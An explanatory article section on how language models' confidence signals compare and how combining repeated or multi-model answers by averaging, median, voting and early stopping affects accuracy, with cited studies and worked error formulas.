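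Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probability. For one Gemma model in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.13, against 0.20 for token probability, and their AUROCs were nearly equal at 0.74 and 0.76. The model was right about three quarters of the time, so its high stated confidence was not far off. High stated confidence is further from actual accuracy on harder questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma 3 4B was right only 16% of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.783, against 0.497 for token probability. Across the models in that study, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions.

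### The signals side by side

The AUROC figures below come from different models and questions, so they show what each signal has achieved and do not rank the signals.

| | Agreement among samples | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text only | Token probabilities | Text only |
| Cost | A full response per sample | Nothing beyond the answer | A few extra tokens |
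| What it measures | How often the model gives the answer | How likely the answer's tokens are after the preceding text | A learned judgment, sensitive to the way of asking |
| Main failure | The same wrong answer every time | Depends on wording and prompt; often near 1 after reasoning | Nearly always high, with few distinct values |
| Calibration | Good for base models that answer directly; too low or too high after reasoning | Best of four signals on multiple-choice questions; poor for free text | Percentages worst of four signals on multiple-choice questions; much better after training with a Brier-based reward |
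| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.71 to 0.79 with eight responses (Del and colleagues) | 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the prompt (Kim and Kang) | 0.73 to 0.81 averaged over eight responses (Del and colleagues); about 0.52 in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* |

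## Combining many answers from one model

A user can also combine repeated answers into a single answer that may be better, by averaging ten numbers or taking a vote among ten names. Several judgments from one person or model, combined this way, are called an inner crowd. The term comes from the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses.

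### The inner crowd in people

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without warning, some immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses had a lower squared error than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and a guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. A preregistered replication in 2014 did not find the benefit of waiting.

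Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) had far more data in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. In each of three years, visitors to Dutch casinos guessed how many objects were in a transparent container, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. They made about 1.2 million guesses, and some 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Because the guesses varied enormously, the study measured errors on a logarithmic scale. In 2013, the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. Across the three years, the average improved on the first guess by 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

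Averaging more guesses from one person soon stopped helping much. Averaging five was as good as averaging 1.4 to 1.7 guesses from different people, and averaging ten was as good as averaging 1.6 to 2.0. Even an unlimited number would have been only about as good as one guess each from two people. Some of the benefit came from learning, since later guesses were better than earlier ones. When van Dolder and van den Assem averaged the guesses in random order to remove this effect, an unlimited number would have been as good as guesses from about 1.5 people.

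Waiting did help in this larger dataset. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18% when they were submitted together and by about 30% when they were made more than five weeks apart. People chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

### What averaging removes

A short derivation explains why the benefit runs out. Write each answer as the truth plus a shared error b, which is the same in every draw, plus an independent random error eₖ with mean 0 and variance σ². The average of K answers then has the error b + ē, where ē is the mean of the random errors. Its expected square is:

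E[(b + ē)²] = b² + 2b·E[ē] + E[ē²] = b² + σ²/K

The middle term is zero because the random errors have mean zero. With b = 3 and σ = 4, the expected squared error is 25 for one answer and 10.6 for the average of ten, and it never falls below 9. Averaging two answers removes half of the random part, averaging five removes 80%, and averaging ten removes 90%, whatever the values of b and σ.

Answers from different people or models can also reduce b. Van Dolder and van den Assem split it into an error μ that everyone shares and a personal error that varies between people with variance τ². Averaging one answer from each of M people gives an expected squared error of:

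μ² + (τ² + σ²)/M

Suppose μ = 1 and τ² = 8, so that b² still averages 9, and that the same split applies to language models:

| Answers averaged | All from one model | Each from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 13 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 9 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 9 | 1 |

In this example, three answers from three models are as good as any number from one. In general, an unlimited number of answers from one source is as good as 1 + σ²/τ² answers from different sources. For the casino guesses, this value was about 1.5, so personal errors had about twice the variance of random errors.

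People may remember their earlier guesses, which is one reason waiting before guessing again might help them. A language model's fresh samples are already independent, so waiting would change nothing. Reducing b requires a different prompt, new information or another model.

### Numerical guesses from models

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tested ways of combining estimates from ten models that are now old. In one set of 15 questions, the models estimated how many marbles, coins or sweets would fill containers such as a measuring cup. Each model answered 30 times at temperature 1, reasoning before each answer. The error is the distance from the truth divided by the truth:

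| | Median | Most common answer | Mean | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |

The median had the lowest error for all ten models. The mean did badly because one absurd answer can ruin it. If 29 answers are 50 and one is a million, the mean is over 33,000 and the median is still 50.

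An error of 1 is poor, since answering "zero" to every question would give the same error. The median had an error below 1 for only five of the ten models. Some of the gains over greedy decoding are also uncertain. Llama's greedy error of 6.55 has a standard error of 5.75, so a few extreme answers probably account for most of that error.

Chuang and colleagues also asked for Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each state in the 2024 US presidential election, and for other quantities from that year, such as Ford's sales. On both sets of questions, the median of five answers was more accurate than the most common of 30 answers. But the median forecasts for the election still favoured the Democrats overall. The formula predicts this for an error that the answers share, because taking more samples does not reduce it.

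### Voting on discrete answers

When the answers are names, multiple-choice options or exact numbers, the usual method is majority voting, which draws K answers and submits the most common one. With enough draws, this is the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is right.

Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 50%, the right answer has 40%, and the other 10% is scattered over many answers. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the right answer, first in this case and then with the two leading probabilities swapped:

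| Answers drawn | Right 40%, wrong 50% | Right 50%, wrong 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 25 | 30% | 70% |
| 100 | 14% | 86% |
| 400 | 2% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

Voting selects the model's most common answer, so with unlimited draws its accuracy over a set of questions is the share on which that answer is right. Suppose the right answer gets 60% of the draws on 80 questions, while on 20 others it gets 30% and one wrong answer gets 50%. Across all 100 questions, a single draw is right 54% of the time, and voting with unlimited draws is right 80% of the time. On the 20 questions, however, voting lowers accuracy from 30% to zero.

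*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) found that voting improved gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. One answer was right 76.3% of the time, a vote among five was right 85.4% of the time, and the estimate for an unlimited vote was 90.0%. Voting among five also did better than having a language model judge the five answers (81.3 to 82.9%) or scoring them with a reward model, which is trained to predict answer quality (about 80%). At least one of the five answers was right 91.0% of the time, so a perfect judge would have beaten the vote by 5.6 points.

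Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no such benefit on yes-or-no questions. They drew 25 answers to each question from each of five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Averaging their results over the models at temperature 1 gives:

| Questions | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a vote among 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (35 expert questions) | 19.7% | 18.9% |
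| BoolQ (100 factual questions) | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Events after the models' training (100) | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Com2Sense (100 common-sense questions, four models) | 63.7% | 46.4% |

Two of these rows need caution. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could already answer, so a model's most common answer to its questions is likely to be wrong. The Com2Sense figures are hard to believe. For gpt-oss-20b, a single answer was right 62.5% of the time, but the vote was right only 38.9% of the time. Even if the model was unanimous whenever the vote was right, the right answer must have received an average of at least 39% of the draws on the questions where the vote was wrong. So many near misses seem unlikely, and the two figures may come from different prompts or contain an error.

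The other two rows show little or no gain. With 100 questions, the margin of error for one model's vote is about 10 percentage points, so these results do not rule out small gains.

Wrong answers to mathematics problems like those in AIME are often scattered. On problems where the vote was wrong, the most common wrong answer made up 20 to 63% of the wrong responses on AIME, against 65 to 87% on MATH, an easier set. Scattering is a better explanation of why combining answers works in mathematics than the one Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give, which is that a verifier can filter out the wrong answers. A verifier can't be the whole explanation, because the votes on the AIME problems used none. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also describe yes-or-no questions as the most favourable case for voting, but these allow no scattering because there is only one wrong answer, so a right answer with 40%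 of the draws loses in the long run.

They also tried "surprisingly popular" voting, which picks the answer that gets a larger share of votes than people predicted, even if a majority chose another. Suppose 80% of a crowd wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the crowd predicts on average that 92% will think so. "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no". This works when a minority knows the right answer and also knows that most people don't. Fresh samples from one model all come from the same weights and prompt, so there is little reason to expect an informed minority among them. The rule brought no consistent gain, and neither did giving more weight to answers with higher stated confidence.

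### One model or several

Pooling answers from different models can make the vote right even when each model's own vote is wrong. Suppose two models each give the right answer 40% of the time, but half the time one gives a wrong answer X and the other gives a different wrong answer Y. Each model's own vote ends up wrong. In an equal mixture of the two, the right answer still has 40% and X and Y have 25% each, so the vote ends up right. If both models favour X, pooling doesn't help.

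Models often favour the same mistake. When several models were wrong on a MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models 10,000 random strings and made them choose A, B, C or D. Although no knowledge could help them choose, some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35. A shared preference for certain letters could explain this, but such a preference wouldn't necessarily affect answers to real questions.

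Komiyama and colleagues found that a mixture of models could beat its best member. On the 2025 AIME problems, voting over an unlimited number of answers scored 90.0% with gpt-oss-20b, 73.0% with the weaker Nemotron Nano, and 93.3% with a mixture of the two. The mixture's gain over gpt-oss-20b is one problem out of 30. In a fairer test, they chose the weights of three-model mixtures on the 2024 problems and applied them to the 2025 problems. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations.

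In *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), three models used photographs to estimate the weights of people and small objects and the prices of products. For the two weight tasks, each model answered 15 times at each of five temperatures. Repeated sampling from one model brought only marginal gains. The main improvement came from taking the median of the three models' answers, even with one answer from each at temperature 0. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

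On average, the median of the three models beat 68% of single guesses. This is a weak test, because the median of three numbers can never be the one furthest from the truth. Some single models beat the median on particular tasks, but none did so consistently. The prompts asked only for a number, which left less room for variation than a chain of reasoning would.

New information made a larger difference in the price task, where adding the product's title to the prompt cut the median's average error from 88% to 45%. Giving a person's height or an object's dimensions did not significantly improve estimates in the weight tasks. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that the title helped because it identified the product, which was the main thing the photograph left uncertain.

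### Combined forecasts

Forecasters often combine probabilities instead of voting on yes or no, and averaging then has a guaranteed benefit. For any set of answers to one question:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the answers

Suppose three forecasts give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts.

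The guarantee covers only the average forecast in the set, so the best one may still do better than the combined forecast. The guarantee also doesn't show how much combining helps in practice. The forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments for bots built on language models, surveyed the makers of 19 prize-winning bots from the second quarter of 2025. Bots that combined several forecasts scored 1,799 points more on average, with a 95% interval from 1,017 to 2,582. The top score was 6,256. This comparison wasn't an experiment, so makers who combined forecasts may also have built better bots in other ways.

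*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that by the fall of 2025, 86% of winning bots combined forecasts. It recommends three to seven runs across different model families. Giving one model several personalities brought little or no improvement in small tests.

The association had disappeared by spring 2026. In Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, the correlation between combining forecasts and a bot's score was −0.19 across 41 bots, and the correlation for using several models was −0.10. Neither was significant. The 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.47 to 0.13, so a small positive association remains possible. Metaculus notes that the survey covered only 48 of the 180 scored bots. If most of those 48 combined forecasts, there were also few bots to compare them with. Comparing the scores of each bot's single runs with the score of its combined forecast would show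 much more clearly whether combining helps.

### When to stop sampling

For numbers, the value of another draw follows from the formula for the average. Going from K to K + 1 answers reduces the expected squared error by:

σ²/K − σ²/(K + 1) = σ² / [K(K + 1)]

Suppose σ² is 16 and another answer is worth drawing only if it reduces the squared error by at least 0.1. The thirteenth answer reduces it by 16/156 = 0.103 and the fourteenth by 16/182 = 0.088, so we should stop after thirteen. In practice, we must estimate σ² from the answers drawn so far. The shared error b does not affect when to stop.

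For a vote, it makes sense to stop early when the leader is clear. Komiyama and colleagues do this with a posterior in which the unknown is the model's own answer distribution:

1. Draw an answer and update the counts.
2. Compute the posterior over the share of each answer, leaving a small weight for answers that have not appeared.
3. Draw 1,000 sets of shares from that posterior and count how often the current leader has the largest share.
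4. Convert this into a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the counts favour the leader being the model's most common answer. Stop if it passes a threshold or if the budget runs out.

In a simplified case with two possible answers and a uniform prior, if the model gives the same answer three times, there is a 94% chance that this is its more common answer, or odds of 15 to 1. After a 7–3 split, the chance for the leading answer is 89%, or odds of about 8 to 1. A rule that requires odds of 10 to 1 would stop sampling after the three identical answers but continue after the 7–3 split.

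On 500 MATH problems with gpt-oss-20b, the stopping rule needed an average of three answers per problem to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten to match a fixed 100. It saved proportionally fewer tokens than answers, because the problems on which it stops early tend to have short responses.

In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou also use prior information from the model's past behaviour. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so their stopping rule tracks the counts of the two leading answers and groups the rest together. They prove that the rule is still asymptotically optimal.

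Both rules look only for the model's most common answer, so they also stop early when the model keeps repeating a misconception.

### Gains from combining and the posterior reading

If a model's answers were draws from an accurate posterior over the correct answer, combining them would be the right policy. The posterior's mean minimizes expected squared error, its median minimizes expected absolute error, and its most probable answer has the best chance of being right. Vul and Pashler took the gain from averaging as evidence that people's guesses are samples from an internal probability distribution.

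But averaging reduces random error from any source, including noise that has nothing to do with the model's beliefs. Suppose a model always answers 3 too high, and a program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each answer. Averaging ten answers cuts the expected squared error from 25 to 10.6, the same gain as before. Without the noise, a single answer would have a squared error of 9.

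The size of the gain is more informative. If the draws come from an accurate posterior with variance V, the truth and each draw both have an expected squared distance of V from the posterior mean. The average of K draws then has an expected squared error of V + V/K, so unlimited averaging should halve the squared error of a single draw, from 2V to V. Over many questions, b² should average the same as σ². The casino guesses don't fit this. The variance of people's personal errors was about twice that of their random errors, even before adding any error that everyone shared, so their guesses varied too little for how wrong they were. This is a limited test, though, because there were only three containers.

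A similar check works for votes. If each answer's frequency p equals its probability of being right, a single draw is right with probability Σp², and a vote over unlimited draws is right with probability max p. Since Σp² is at least (max p)², the accuracy of single draws over a set of questions can't be lower than the square of the vote's accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b on the AIME problems, the vote's accuracy of 90.0% implies at least 81% for single draws, but their accuracy was 76.3%. The answers disagreed more than they would if drawn from an accurate posterior, which fits the earlier finding that agreement can be too low after reasoning. The gap amounts to only one or two of the 30 problems, so it is weak evidence by itself.

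The yes-or-no questions about later events suggest the opposite failure. Single answers were right about half the time. An accurate posterior over two answers would be right that rarely only if it gave each answer 50% on every question. The most common of 25 answers would then change about half the time in a second batch. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that it changed in only 2.9% of cases between temperatures of 0.7 and 1, which suggests that the models mostly gave the same answer each time to questions they could not answer.
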